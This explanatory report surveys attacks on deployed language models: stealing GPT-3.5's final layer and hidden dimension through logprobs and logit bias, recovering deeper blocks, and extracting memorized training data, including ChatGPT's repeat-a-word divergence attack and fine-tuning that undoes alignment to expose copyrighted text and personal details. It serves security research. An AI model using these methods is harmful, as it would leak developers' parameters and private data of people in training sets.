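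The paper's abstract puts the cost of recovering the last layer of "gpt-3.5-turbo" at under $2,000, which is the estimate for the instruct version. The estimate for the 1106 version is four times as high, although the paper gives the same limit of 400 million queries for both. The difference probably comes from seven hidden tokens that OpenAI's chat format added to every gpt-3.5-turbo query. A query with a one-token prompt and a one-token reply therefore used nine tokens instead of two, which would make it 4.5 times as expensive at the same price per token, close to the reported ratio. Carlini and colleagues report the overhead but don't explicitly give it as the reason for the two estimates.

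### A public estimate for GPT-3.5

OpenAI's number stayed private, but Finlayson and colleagues published their own estimate for a different version of the model, gpt-3.5-turbo-0125. They queried it between February 1 and 19, 2024, using the same combination of logprobs and logit bias.

Another problem was that OpenAI's API could return different logprobs for identical queries. The researchers suspected that several copies of the model were running on different hardware, each with slightly different rounding. To avoid mixing outputs from different copies, they left two tokens unbiased in each query instead of one. Biasing other tokens doesn't change the gap between these two tokens' logprobs, so the researchers could use the gap to identify which copy had answered. This left only three of the five returned logprobs for new tokens. For a model with a 100,000-token vocabulary and four copies,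 they estimated that one full list of logprobs would take 133,000 queries, compared with 25,000 if identical queries always returned the same logprobs.

Finlayson and colleagues estimated that recovering the model's whole output space, which contains the same information as $W \cdot G$, would cost $512 through an API with consistent answers and $2,724 through one with four copies of the model. Carlini and colleagues' estimate for the instruct version was in the same range, at $2,000. Without logprobs, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that a plain binary search would cost $16,384. That figure is probably too low, because it assumes 8 queries per logit, the base-10 logarithm of the required precision, whereas a search that halves the range each time would need about 27.

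They found that the singular values of nearly 6,000 outputs dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They treated this as an upper limit because some outputs might have been corrupted, and guessed that the true hidden dimension was 4,096, since model designers conventionally choose powers of two. That dimension would suggest a model using around 7 billion parameters per token.

The measurement is more convincing than the guess, because many models have hidden dimensions that are not powers of two, including babbage-002 at 1,536 and two of the LLaMA models at 5,120 and 6,656. A value inside the measured range, such as 4,608 (three times 1,536), would also fit the data, without assuming that any outputs were corrupted. OpenAI has confirmed a figure for two GPT-3.5 models, but only privately, so outsiders can't use it to check the guess.

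### What the stolen layer is worth

The last layer is a small part of a large model. It has 131 million parameters in LLaMA 7B, about 2% of the total, and 262 million in LLaMA 65B, or 0.4%. The share shrinks because doubling the hidden dimension doubles the size of the last layer but roughly quadruples the size of each layer below it. An attacker can't use the last layer to generate text without the rest of the model.

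Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that learning this layer has no obvious immediate consequences. They consider the result important mainly as the first precise theft of any parameters from a deployed transformer. They suggest that the layer might help with other attacks, or reveal whether a company's fine-tuning service changes the last layer, but they tested neither idea. The hidden dimension may be more useful to a competitor, as a rough guide to the model's size.

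Finlayson and colleagues were less worried, arguing that knowing the hidden dimension would not help a competitor build a better model and that companies had no need to change their APIs. They thought the attack was more useful to customers, who could use it to check what they were buying. Each model's outputs lie in their own low-dimensional space, which identifies the model like a signature. In a test on successive saved versions of a small Pythia model, an output fitted only the version that had produced it. If a provider's logits change but this space stays the same, the provider may have changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the space changes too, the provider has changed the last layer. The same test could expose a company that secretly serves someone else's open model under its own name.

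Recovering the last layer would be more useful to an attacker if it helped recover the layers below it. Several 2026 papers have recovered deeper parts of a transformer, but only by giving the attacker much more access than an API does. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* attacks the feed-forward blocks of Qwen, Llama and Gemma, three families of open models. These blocks multiply together two learned transformations of their input. The attack feeds a block an input $x$ and then $-x$. Half the difference between the two outputs helps determine the size of the weights, and half their sum helps determine their signs. On six Qwen layers running at high precision, the recovered blocks' typical error was below one part in 100,000. At the lower precisions tested, the typical error ranged from 0.3% to 4.6%, and no recovered block matched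 every stored weight.

Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, used a related approach on small image classifiers. Each hidden unit in a feed-forward block bends the output along its own direction, so they measured how the slope of the output changed as they moved the input. With 8,193 queries to a block, they recovered those directions with an average similarity above 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. They then fitted the remaining parameters and put the copied block into the original classifier, which gave the same answer as before on more than 92% of images. The number of queries grows with the square of the block's input size, from 8,193 for 64 inputs to about 34 million for 4,096 by their formula.

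Both attacks require the attacker to feed arbitrary numbers directly into a block and read what comes out. Hasan and Vassilev suggest this could happen where a company splits a model across several machines or lets outsiders run its modules separately. An ordinary API doesn't allow it, and according to the GLU paper, working back from a model's final outputs to a block's outputs is an unsolved problem.

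Work on attention, the other main component of a transformer, is at an earlier stage. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies when queries can recover attention weights in theory. It describes its setting as somewhat simplified and without immediate implications for deployed models.

In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 120 studies of the security of language models offered as services. They searched for work up to June 2026 and list only the two 2024 papers, by Carlini and colleagues and by Finlayson and colleagues, under extracting weights from logits. They caution that their coverage of recent work is incomplete, but none of the newer attacks described here takes a second layer from a production language model through its API.

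### Compared with distillation

A competitor who wants a model's abilities rather than its parameters can use distillation, which means sending the model many prompts and training another model on the answers. This approximately copies the whole model's behavior and needs only text from the API. Stealing the last layer recovers a small part of the model's parameters almost exactly, but the attacker can't do much with them. Carlini and colleagues leave open whether attacks like theirs threaten developers more than distillation already does.

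Zhou and colleagues cite a finding by Gudibande and colleagues that imitators mostly picked up a model's style and rarely its factual accuracy or abilities, and conclude that this limits the threat distillation poses to the most advanced models. But that finding dates from 2023 and is weak evidence about what a well-funded developer could copy from a much stronger model today. Even distillation that transfers abilities poorly gives an imitator more than the stolen layer, which transfers none on its own.

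The two methods can also work together. A full list of probabilities contains more information for training a copy than a single chosen token, but normally takes an attacker tens of thousands of queries to collect. An attacker who already knows the model's output space can calculate most of the list instead. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 and a hidden dimension of 4,096, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that this would reduce the number of queries needed for a full list from 20,000 to about 800. They still considered the added danger small, since people could already distill models without it. Even 800 queries per token of training data is a lot when one query can return an entire answer as ordinary text.

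Distillation is also harder for a company to block. The attack on the last layer depends on the logit bias, so a company can stop this version by removing that setting, though customers who use it would lose it. Distillation uses the same text that the company sells to everyone. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) notes that attackers who copy a model's behavior send many queries that each look plausible. A company therefore has to look for suspicious patterns across an account's traffic, because a single query may reveal little.

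## How memorized training data is recognized and counted

Extracting training data requires finding prompts that make a model reproduce memorized text, then proving that the output is training data. The proof is difficult because a model can also write new text that looks copied. In 2021 a team that included Carlini and Tramèr prompted GPT-2 with short strings from the web and searched Google by hand for the outputs. They confirmed about 600 memorized examples, roughly 0.00001% of the training set. Other researchers gave models the beginnings of actual training passages and found that many models could complete about 1% of their training data.

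Nasr and colleagues found that these figures were so far apart mostly because the attacks already produced plenty of training text, but nobody had been able to check enough of the output to notice. They had also considered the possibility that an attacker without the training set could retrieve very little.

### Extractable and discoverable memorization

The two kinds of study measure different things. In the definitions that Nasr and colleagues use, a training text $x$ is extractably memorized if someone without the training set can construct a prompt $p$ that makes the model produce it:

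$$\text{Gen}(p) = x$$

For discoverable memorization the equation is the same, but $p$ has to be the text that really precedes $x$ in the training set.

Suppose a choir's web page is in the training set and reads "The Elm Street choir rehearses on Tuesdays in the old bakery, and new members should bring a music stand." A tester who has the training set types "The Elm Street choir rehearses on Tuesdays", and the model supplies the rest word for word. The second half of the sentence is discoverably memorized. An attacker who has never heard of the choir types a few random words from Wikipedia, and the model happens to emit the whole sentence. The sentence is then extractably memorized. (A real test would need a longer passage.)

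Discoverable memorization is much easier to measure, and researchers have often treated it as an upper limit on what an attacker could get.

### Proving that an output is training data

Nasr and colleagues kept the 2021 prompting method but changed how they checked for memorization. They downloaded 100 megabytes of Wikipedia, cut hundreds of millions of five-token prompts from it at random, and let each model continue them. They counted an output as memorized if it contained at least 50 consecutive tokens (a long sentence or two of English) that also appeared verbatim in the training set.

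They chose 50 tokens by measuring how long a coincidental match can be. They compared RedPajama, one of the largest public datasets, with news articles written after its creation, found no overlap longer than 25 tokens apart from direct quotations, and doubled that figure to be safe. They also discarded predictable strings such as number lists and repeated spaces. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but models that memorized more than others under a 50-token rule also did so at 40 or 100.

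Training sets can run to trillions of tokens, so scanning one for every output would take far too long. The researchers used a suffix array, an index that sorts every position in a text alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the sorted endings are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". Any string that occurs in the word must begin one of these endings. To look for "nan", a program first checks the third entry, "anana". Since "nan" comes later in the alphabet, the program drops the first three entries and checks the fifth, "na". "Nan" comes later again, which leaves only "nana", and that begins with "nan". Each check halves the remaining list, so searching a trillion positions takes about 40 checks.

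This works directly for models whose developers publish the training data. Many developers release a model's parameters but not its training set, so for those models the researchers combined four public datasets as a substitute: the Pile (400 GB), RefinedWeb (1,080 GB), RedPajama (2,240 GB) and Dolma (5,600 GB). Most of this nine-terabyte reference corpus comes from the web, so it probably overlaps heavily with what companies train on. The researchers split its 45-terabyte index into 32 parts to fit into memory. Building the index and running all the searches took three weeks on one large machine.

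The method mostly errs by undercounting. It misses training text that the corpus lacks, copies with a single changed word, and anything shorter than 50 tokens. To see how much it missed, the researchers searched Google by hand for 494 ChatGPT outputs. They found 150 on the web, but only 70 in the corpus. Some of that difference arises because the manual search also accepted near-verbatim copies, and a page that Google finds may not have been in ChatGPT's training set. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about the researchers' estimate that doubling the corpus would uncover only 20% more. That estimate assumed that any added text would resemble the text they already had.

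### Results from a billion tokens per model

Nasr and colleagues generated one billion tokens from each of the 17 models with public parameters. The table lists 14 of these models. Its last column shows the estimated number of sequences that further queries would reveal.

| Model | Training set public | Output tokens inside a copied passage | Unique 50-token sequences (millions) | Estimated total (millions) |
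|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama 3B | yes | 0.772% | 1.60 | 7.23 |
| RedPajama 7B | yes | 1.438% | 2.90 | 11.33 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | yes | 0.160% | 0.37 | 2.11 |
| GPT-Neo 6B | yes | 0.220% | 0.59 | 3.56 |
| Pythia 1.4B | yes | 0.453% | 0.81 | 4.37 |
| Pythia 6.9B | yes | 0.548% | 1.28 | 6.76 |
| LLaMA 7B | no | 0.294% | 0.63 | 3.27 |
| LLaMA 65B | no | 0.789% | 2.93 | 16.72 |
| Mistral 7B | no | 0.515% | 1.32 | 7.72 |
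| Falcon 7B | no | 0.069% | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| Falcon 40B | no | 0.122% | 0.20 | 1.29 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | no | 0.135% | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| OPT 1.3B | no | 0.031% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| OPT 6.7B | no | 0.094% | 0.11 | 0.58 |

The share of copied tokens can mislead on its own, because a model that emitted one memorized license text thousands of times would score highly while revealing almost nothing. The researchers therefore also counted unique sequences. These sequences must overlap, since there are too many to fit into the copied tokens end to end. A copied passage of 60 tokens, for example, contains 11 different 50-token sequences. The millions of sequences in the table are thus not millions of separate documents, and they are only roughly comparable to the 600 examples found in GPT-2 in 2021. Still, about 1.35 million of the billion tokens GPT-2 generated were in copied passages, counting repeats, which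 is far more text than the manual search had confirmed.

Within each family, the larger model produced more unique memorized sequences. Longer training also seems to increase memorization. The OPT models were trained relatively briefly and memorized little, while LLaMA was trained for an unusually long time and memorized much more.

Mistral 7B emitted 13 times as many unique memorized sequences as Falcon 7B, a model of similar size and accuracy. The difference is probably real. A reference corpus that resembled Mistral's training data more closely than Falcon's could produce such a gap, but this one includes RefinedWeb, which is part of Falcon's training data, so any bias from the corpus should have made Falcon's copies easier to find.

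The two definitions can be compared directly on GPT-Neo 6B, because earlier researchers had already tested which training passages it could complete. Nasr and colleagues checked the same passages against several hundred billion tokens of the model's output.

| | Discoverable | Not discoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Extractable | 1,799 | 618 |
| Not extractable | 3,211 | 11,019 |

The attack recovered about 35% of the discoverably memorized passages without using the training set. It also produced 618 memorized passages that the test for discoverable memorization had missed, so that test does not give a true upper limit. The researchers suspect the test was too strict, because it counted a passage only if the model reproduced it while always choosing the highest-scoring token.

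### Estimating what an attack has not yet found

Generating a billion tokens from a model doesn't extract all the text it has memorized. GPT-Neo 6B was still producing new memorized text at a nearly steady rate after several hundred billion tokens. The early rate is also a poor guide to the total. Pythia 1.4B at first produced more new memorized text than GPT-Neo 6B, then fell behind as its memorized output became repetitive.

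Ecologists have a similar problem when they count fish. If they mark 100 fish, return them to the lake and later find marks on 10 of the 50 they catch, the lake should hold about 500 fish, because the 100 marked fish make up about a fifth of the total. The calculation assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch. That assumption fails for memorized passages, because models emit some far more often than others. The frequent ones turn up in both samples, which makes the estimated total too low.

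Nasr and colleagues instead used a method named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, which is based on how often each find has recurred. In its simplest form, the chance that the next find is new is estimated as the share of finds so far that have appeared exactly once. If an attacker has collected 1,000 memorized sequences and 700 appeared only once, the next has about a 70% chance of being new. The researchers used a smoothed version of this rule to simulate the next find, updated the counts, and repeated the process to project far ahead.

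The projection is still too low when the sample is small, because a small sample provides little information about passages too rare to have appeared in it. From one billion tokens, the method predicted that GPT-Neo 6B would yield 3.56 million unique sequences, but the researchers extracted more than 30 million from 500 times as many tokens. The estimates in the table are therefore best read as minimums. Three alternative formulas from ecology and epidemiology gave even lower estimates.

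### Near-copies from image generators

Tramèr also coauthored *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, January 2023), a study of image generators. The team attacked Stable Diffusion, an openly released model trained on 160 million captioned images. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. To make a new picture, it starts from random noise and cleans it up step by step, guided by a text prompt.

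The researchers picked the 350,000 most-duplicated images in the training set and used their captions as prompts. They generated 500 images for each caption, or 175 million in all. Different random noise should lead to different images, so if at least 10 of the 500 came out nearly identical, they flagged that image as probably memorized. They compared images tile by tile, because otherwise any two with large gray backgrounds looked alike.

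The researchers then compared the flagged images with the training images. They found 94 that were within 0.15 of an original, on a scale of pixel differences from 0 to 1. The paper gives the total after inspection by eye as 109, but it also gives the number added as 13, which would make 107. More than half of the extracted images were photographs of a recognizable person.

Most of the extracted images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set, partly because the researchers had searched only among heavily duplicated images. They also tried to extract the 10,000 most unusual images in Stable Diffusion's training set and recovered none. Imagen, a larger unreleased Google model, reproduced 3 of the 500 most unusual images in its own training set, and each of those 3 appeared there only once. Duplication makes memorization much more likely but isn't necessary for it.

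Imagen also reproduced 23 of its 1,000 most-duplicated training images. The researchers call this a much higher rate than Stable Diffusion's, but the two tests aren't equivalent, because Stable Diffusion's list of 350,000 images extends to ones with far fewer copies. The test on unusual images is better evidence that Imagen memorized more.

In a more controlled experiment, they used CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 tiny training images. They trained 16 small models, each on a random half of those images, and generated about a million images. These included 1,280 of the training images, or about 2.5% of the training set. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that these attacks had a lot of help, including known captions and a searchable training set. The captions serve much the same purpose as the true opening of a text passage, so the Stable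 Diffusion test is closer to measuring discoverable memorization than to a blind attack.

Within months, *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) matched the attack while running the model several orders of magnitude fewer times. Webster also found copies that were largely intact but needed masking to recognize, even from newer systems whose developers had removed duplicates from the training set.

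### Measuring probabilities and near-copies

The usual test for discoverable memorization lets a model answer once, always choosing its top token. Real users often get randomly sampled answers and can ask again. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore measure the probability $p_z$ that a model completes a passage exactly in one attempt. The chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p_z)^n$, so reaching a chance of $p$ takes

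$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}$$

attempts. In one of their examples, Pythia 12B's top choices matched a training passage for 36 tokens. The correct 37th token ranked second, so the standard test went off course and recorded a failure. With random sampling, the model completed the whole 50-token ending 16.2% of the time. An attacker would need about six attempts on average, and 14 for a 90% chance of success.

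A tester can measure $p_z$ without running all those attempts, by feeding the model the real passage once and multiplying the probabilities it gives to each correct token. By the standard test, Pythia 2.8B had memorized 1.3% of 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, a public collection of corporate correspondence, while the new measure gave a rate of up to 9.04%. The new rate is below 1.3%, however, if an attacker must be 99.9% sure of success and can make fewer than about 169 attempts per passage.

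With enough attempts, a model might produce a passage by luck. To test this, Hayes and colleagues ran the same measurement on emails that were not in the model's training data. Of these, 0.3% had a 90% chance of appearing within 500,000 attempts, compared with 4.4% of the training emails. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends the measure to language models that generate text by diffusion.

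An average over a training set is a poor guide to how much of any one work a model has memorized, which is what matters to an author suing over a book. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They moved through each book 10 characters at a time, gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. They counted a passage as memorized if that probability was above 0.1%. This threshold is demanding, because even a model that gave every correct token a 90% probability would produce all 50 only 0.5% of the time. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *1984* and the first Harry Potter book almost entirely. Given only the opening words of the Harry Potter book, it generated a nearly perfect copy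 of the whole.

Exact matching also misses copies that differ only by a comma. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. LLaMA 13B produced the exact ending of a passage with a probability of 14.3% and two slightly different versions with probabilities of 14.8% and 6.7%, for a total of 35.8%. Adding up the probabilities of all near-copies is impossible, since changing at most two tokens out of 50 already allows more than a trillion versions. The researchers' method follows only the most probable continuations, typically 20 at a time, and adds up the probabilities of the near-copies among them, so the sum may be too low but never too high. The method raised the share of Wikipedia passages that counted as extractable from OLMo 2 32B from 1.42% to 2.57%.

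### What a match proves

A successful completion does not prove that the exact passage was in the training set. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, deleted the passages that each could complete, and trained again from scratch. The new models could still complete as many as 40% of the deleted passages. In every such case the researchers checked, they found near-duplicates that the deletion had missed. When they also removed any text sharing even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the models could still complete about 1%, and these were increasingly simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

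The researchers could also deliberately make a model reproduce a text it had never seen intact. They took recent texts that the models had not seen, made up to 2,000 garbled versions of each, and trained existing models on those versions. A model with only half a billion parameters learned to reproduce a text exactly from versions with about half the tokens replaced by random ones.

These results mainly weaken the claim that a developer used one particular document. They cast less doubt on the counts by Nasr and colleagues, who required a match of 50 tokens. In the main experiments behind these results, the models had to produce only 25 tokens after a 25-token prompt. Also, if a developer publishes the training set, any match found in it is certainly training text. If the training set is secret, the match may come from a near-duplicate of the document in the reference corpus.

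Researchers also disagree about how to describe what a model holds. Hayes and colleagues write that models do not "contain" bitwise copies of their training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), which reports near-verbatim extraction of whole books from a commercial model, treats it as settled that memorized text is encoded in the weights. Both can be true, since a model can encode a passage without storing it as a file. Nasr and colleagues estimate that verbatim training text takes up about 10% of GPT-Neo 6B's capacity. Cooper and colleagues explain that the wording matters in court because a judge who considered the model itself an infringing copy could order it destroyed.

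In 2026, researchers disagreed about how long a match must be to count as memorization. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that commercial models, after further training on novels, could reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this figure counts matches of only five words, whereas the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The prompts also contained detailed plot summaries of the passages, so a capable model could produce short phrases from the book without having memorized them. Cooper accepts that the longest passages, of up to about 460 words, are genuine extraction.

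Cooper has developed competing measures of book memorization, but the paper's results support the objection. For 24 of its 243 combinations of book and model, the paper reported that the model had memorized 20–51% of the book, even though the model produced no matching passage longer than 20 words. The paper did not run the same procedure on books published after the models' training, which would show how much of the coverage is coincidence.

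## Extracting training data from ChatGPT and later chat models

The method that produced millions of memorized sequences from open models recovered almost nothing from ChatGPT. Nasr and colleagues adapted it for chat by prompting gpt-3.5-turbo to repeat five random tokens and continue from them. In one example, the model copied the fragment, then produced a greeting and an offer of help. Only 0.02% of the 50 million output tokens fell inside a 50-token passage that also appeared in the researchers' corpus of web text. Even OPT 1.3B, a much less capable model with the lowest rate among the open models, reached 0.031%.

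The rate for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related OpenAI model that follows instructions but isn't a chatbot, was 0.85%, about 40 times as high as ChatGPT's. This suggests that ChatGPT's low rate didn't mean it had memorized very little.

A chatbot is harder to attack than a base model. The chat software puts the user's message into a template, and the model always starts at the beginning of a reply, so an attacker can't make it directly continue an unfinished sentence. Alignment training also teaches the model to answer as an assistant. The researchers gave ChatGPT the opening of a passage about the BBC, cut off just before the number of staff, and asked it to continue. ChatGPT replied that the user hadn't provided complete information. The researchers later found that it had memorized the passage.

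### The divergence attack

Nasr and colleagues got around both obstacles by asking ChatGPT to repeat one word, such as "poem", forever. ChatGPT wrote the word several hundred times, then switched to unrelated text. The researchers call this divergence, and it happened almost every time, according to a chapter on the attack in *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024). Most of the unrelated text was nonsense, but a small part of it came word for word from the training data.

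Other people noticed the same odd behavior in early August 2023, about a month after the researchers did. Like the researchers at first, they didn't realize that some of the text was training data.

Asking ChatGPT to repeat "company" produced 164 times as much training text as asking it to repeat "know". Only single-token words worked. When asked to repeat a word of more than one token, ChatGPT either kept repeating it or declined the task.

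The researchers could measure the repetition more closely on the instruct model because its API returned probabilities. Once that model had repeated a single-token word about 250 times, the probability of another repeat fell quickly from 90% to below 0.1%. For words of two or three tokens, the probability was still above 99% after several thousand repeats. They had no explanation for the difference.

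Their tentative explanation for why the model starts producing training text is that a repeated token acts like an end-of-document marker. During pretraining, developers join many documents into one long text and put a special marker between them. A page about gardening might come just before a court ruling, so the model learns to ignore everything before a marker. A user who could send this marker might make a chatbot ignore the conversation and write as it did in pretraining. OpenAI's API blocks the marker, but a long run of one word may have a similar effect.

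The evidence comes from LLaMA 7B, an open model whose internals the researchers could inspect. For each token, a language model computes a vector called an attention query, which helps determine how much it draws on each earlier part of the text. As LLaMA processed the same token repeatedly, the query in its last layer became very similar to the query for its start-of-text marker, which did not happen with ordinary text. But LLaMA 7B did not emit training data after it diverged, so the experiment helps explain why a model abandons its task, but not why ChatGPT then recited memorized text.

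### What the attack recovered

The researchers extracted more than 10,000 unique passages from ChatGPT with $200 of queries. A revised version of the paper, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), reports 27,171 for the same $200. ChatGPT produced training text 150 times as often as it had under the first method, and three times as often as the instruct model. Both passage counts exclude training text that was missing from the researchers' corpus. This may have been a lot, since their manual web search had found about twice as many matches as the corpus.

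Several hundred passages were longer than 1,000 characters. The longest, a website's terms of service, had more than 4,000. The researchers also found all of Poe's poem "The Raven", paragraphs from novels, the abstract of a paper in *Nature* and an exact bitcoin address. A bitcoin address is a long random string, so a model could hardly produce one by chance. Other passages revealed much less, such as alphabetical lists of countries and standard copyright notices.

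Nasr and colleagues checked 15,000 outputs for personal information. They used pattern-matching and a language model to find names, birthdays, phone numbers, and email and street addresses, then looked these up in the corpus to rule out any that ChatGPT had invented. Memorized personal information appeared in 16.9% of all the outputs and in 85.8% of those that seemed to contain personal information. One output contained a person's email signature with their contact details.

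The 16.9% figure applies to outputs of the attack, not ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The researchers could confirm only details that appeared in public datasets, so every confirmed detail was already on the web, and the method would have missed anything ChatGPT had memorized from a private source. The 2025 version counts only phone numbers and email addresses, which its software detected in 9.5% of 15,309 outputs.

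An attacker without a nine-terabyte corpus needs another way to tell training text from nonsense. The researchers tested a score from the 2021 work on GPT-2, which compares how predictable a text is to the model with how much an ordinary compression program can shrink it. If the model easily predicts a text that barely compresses, such as a random serial number, it has probably memorized it. The researchers describe this test as highly precise, but even at its strictest setting, only about 30% of the outputs it selected turned up in a manual web search. An attacker relying on it would still have to sort through many false positives.

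### Measured and estimated totals

According to the abstract of the 2023 paper, an attacker can extract gigabytes of training data from several models, including ChatGPT. For ChatGPT, the gigabyte figure is an extrapolation. Nearly all of the recovered passages were shorter than 1,000 characters, so even 27,171 of them would total at most about 30 megabytes.

Nasr and colleagues made two estimates of what a larger budget would produce. One used the Good–Turing method, which they had also applied to open models, and gave a minimum of 1.5 million unique 50-token sequences. They advised against relying on this figure because the method had become accurate on GPT-Neo 6B only after about 500 million examples, and they had less than a thousandth as many from ChatGPT.

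For the second estimate, the researchers assumed that ChatGPT would keep producing new passages in roughly the way GPT-Neo 6B had. That gave hundreds of millions of sequences, or about a gigabyte of text. Two findings give some support for a total far above the measured one. More than 93% of the passages had appeared only once, which suggests that most further finds would also have been new, and ChatGPT was producing new memorized sequences at a higher rate than any of the open models.

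Still, GPT-Neo 6B is a different model, and the researchers had attacked it differently. Their tests on open models had also shown that early extraction rates can be misleading. A gigabyte is plausible, but the researchers recovered at most a few percent of that.

ChatGPT may have memorized so much because OpenAI trained it on the same text many times. A small model trained for longer can match a larger one and is cheaper to run, but the web has only so much good text, so longer training means repeating some of it. The researchers could only speculate about OpenAI's training, but in public models trained on subsets of one dataset, they could extract a larger share of the data when the model had been trained on it more times.

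### What alignment had hidden

The attack gave the researchers a set of passages that ChatGPT had certainly memorized. To see whether an ordinary test would have found them, they gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each of the 1,000 longest passages and checked whether it supplied the rest.

| Model | Exact completion | Exact or nearly exact |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo (chat) | 3.5% | about 7.5% |
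| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 75% | 84% |

ChatGPT completed fewer than 10% of the passages, even though it had produced all of them during the attack. A tester who relied on this method would have concluded that ChatGPT had memorized very little.

OpenAI had probably fine-tuned ChatGPT and the instruct model on different data, so passages that both had memorized most likely came from pretraining and survived fine-tuning.

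OpenAI had also aligned the instruct model to some extent and never released the base model behind the two, so this is not a clean comparison between a base model and an aligned one. Meta released both the base and chat versions of LLaMA 2, which allows a better test. When Nasr and colleagues prompted the largest base model with random text for the 2025 paper, 4.11% of its output tokens matched the corpus, compared with zero for the chat version.

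### Undoing alignment by fine-tuning

Javier Rando of ETH Zurich joined the project for the 2025 version and ran the experiments for its second attack. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune some of its models on their own examples, and the researchers used this service to make chat models continue text as a base model would. They then prompted each model with 1,000 random fragments of Wikipedia. The table gives the best result for each model.

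| Model | Copied tokens before fine-tuning | Copied tokens after fine-tuning | Outputs with a copied passage after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.08% | 16.87% | 23.73% |
| GPT-4 | 0.60% | 11.35% | 20.46% |
| LLaMA2-Chat 70B | 0.0% | 1.44% | 3.71% |

Fine-tuning cost $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4. For GPT-3.5, the paper gives the increase as 210 times in one place and more than 900 times in another. The smaller figure uses the table's 0.08% baseline, and the larger one appears to use the 0.02% from the earlier test on 50 million tokens. That test was far larger, so its baseline should be more reliable. The fine-tuned model's rate was measured on only 1,000 outputs.

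A fine-tuned model might repeat the text it has just been trained on, so the researchers compared the outputs with the fine-tuning data. GPT-3.5 had repeated no 50-token sequences from it, and GPT-4 had repeated only 94 out of 195,382. The rest of the copied text must have come from earlier training.

The best results depended on the first attack, because the researchers had fine-tuned those models on passages extracted through divergence. When they used ordinary public documents instead, the rate for GPT-3.5 was 4.27%, still far above the baseline but only about a quarter of the best result.

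The fine-tuned LLaMA 2 chat model reached only about a third of the base model's extraction rate, so a stronger attack might recover more training data. The GPT-4 experiments relied on limited access that OpenAI had granted to researchers, so an ordinary customer could not necessarily have repeated them at the time.

An attacker can't choose which text the divergence attack extracts, but can prompt a fine-tuned model for a particular document. Given the beginning of a passage known to be memorized, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly in more than 75% of cases. For excerpts from published books, it succeeded about 4% of the time, and GPT-4 about 6%. The book rates are hard to interpret because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of the excerpts were in the training data.

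Fine-tuned GPT-4 also reproduced parts of many *New York Times* articles named in the newspaper's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. It did less well on randomly chosen articles from the same period. The newspaper may have picked articles for its lawsuit that the models were already known to repeat. If so, the random articles better indicate how much of the *Times* GPT-4 had memorized.

### Divergence in Gemini and open models

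The fine-tuning attack worked on GPT-4, but the divergence attack did not. In 2023 the researchers had also tried divergence on other production models and knew of none besides ChatGPT that was vulnerable. The 2025 version adds Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a later model. Gemini diverged in 44% of 3,750 attempts, and 0.35% of the tokens in the divergent outputs came from known web text. The researchers traced these to 23 documents for a total of $113, or about $5 per document, compared with two cents or less per passage from ChatGPT.

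All 12 open models in the study also diverged, but at very different rates, such as 85.3% for Pythia 1.4B and 32.3% for OPT 1.3B. Their outputs almost never contained memorized text. LLaMA 65B, for example, diverged into training data in less than 0.14% of cases, although it had produced nearly three million memorized sequences in response to random prompts. Divergence alone is therefore not enough to make a model output memorized text. The 2025 version leaves the cause of divergence to future research.

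### Reproduction in ordinary use

Researchers designed these attacks to extract training data. OpenAI has argued that such methods break its usage rules and that its models otherwise rarely repeat training text. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024), Aerni, Rando and colleagues, mostly at ETH Zurich, tested how often models copy text in response to ordinary requests.

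The researchers wrote or collected 3,696 prompts for 15 kinds of writing, including travel posts, satire, film reviews, tutorials and encyclopedia articles. They gave these to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. For each answer, they measured the share of characters that belonged to a string of at least 50 characters found verbatim in a ten-terabyte collection of web text. Fifty characters is about nine words. The ChatGPT study required matches of 50 tokens, or 150 to 200 characters, so the two studies' percentages are not comparable.

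By this measure, the average share of copied text ranged from about 7% for Gemini 1.5 to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus. The researchers found similar rates in more than 70,000 real conversations with older chatbots. Informative writing contained 3 to 10 times as much matching text as creative writing, and encyclopedia articles averaged over 27%.

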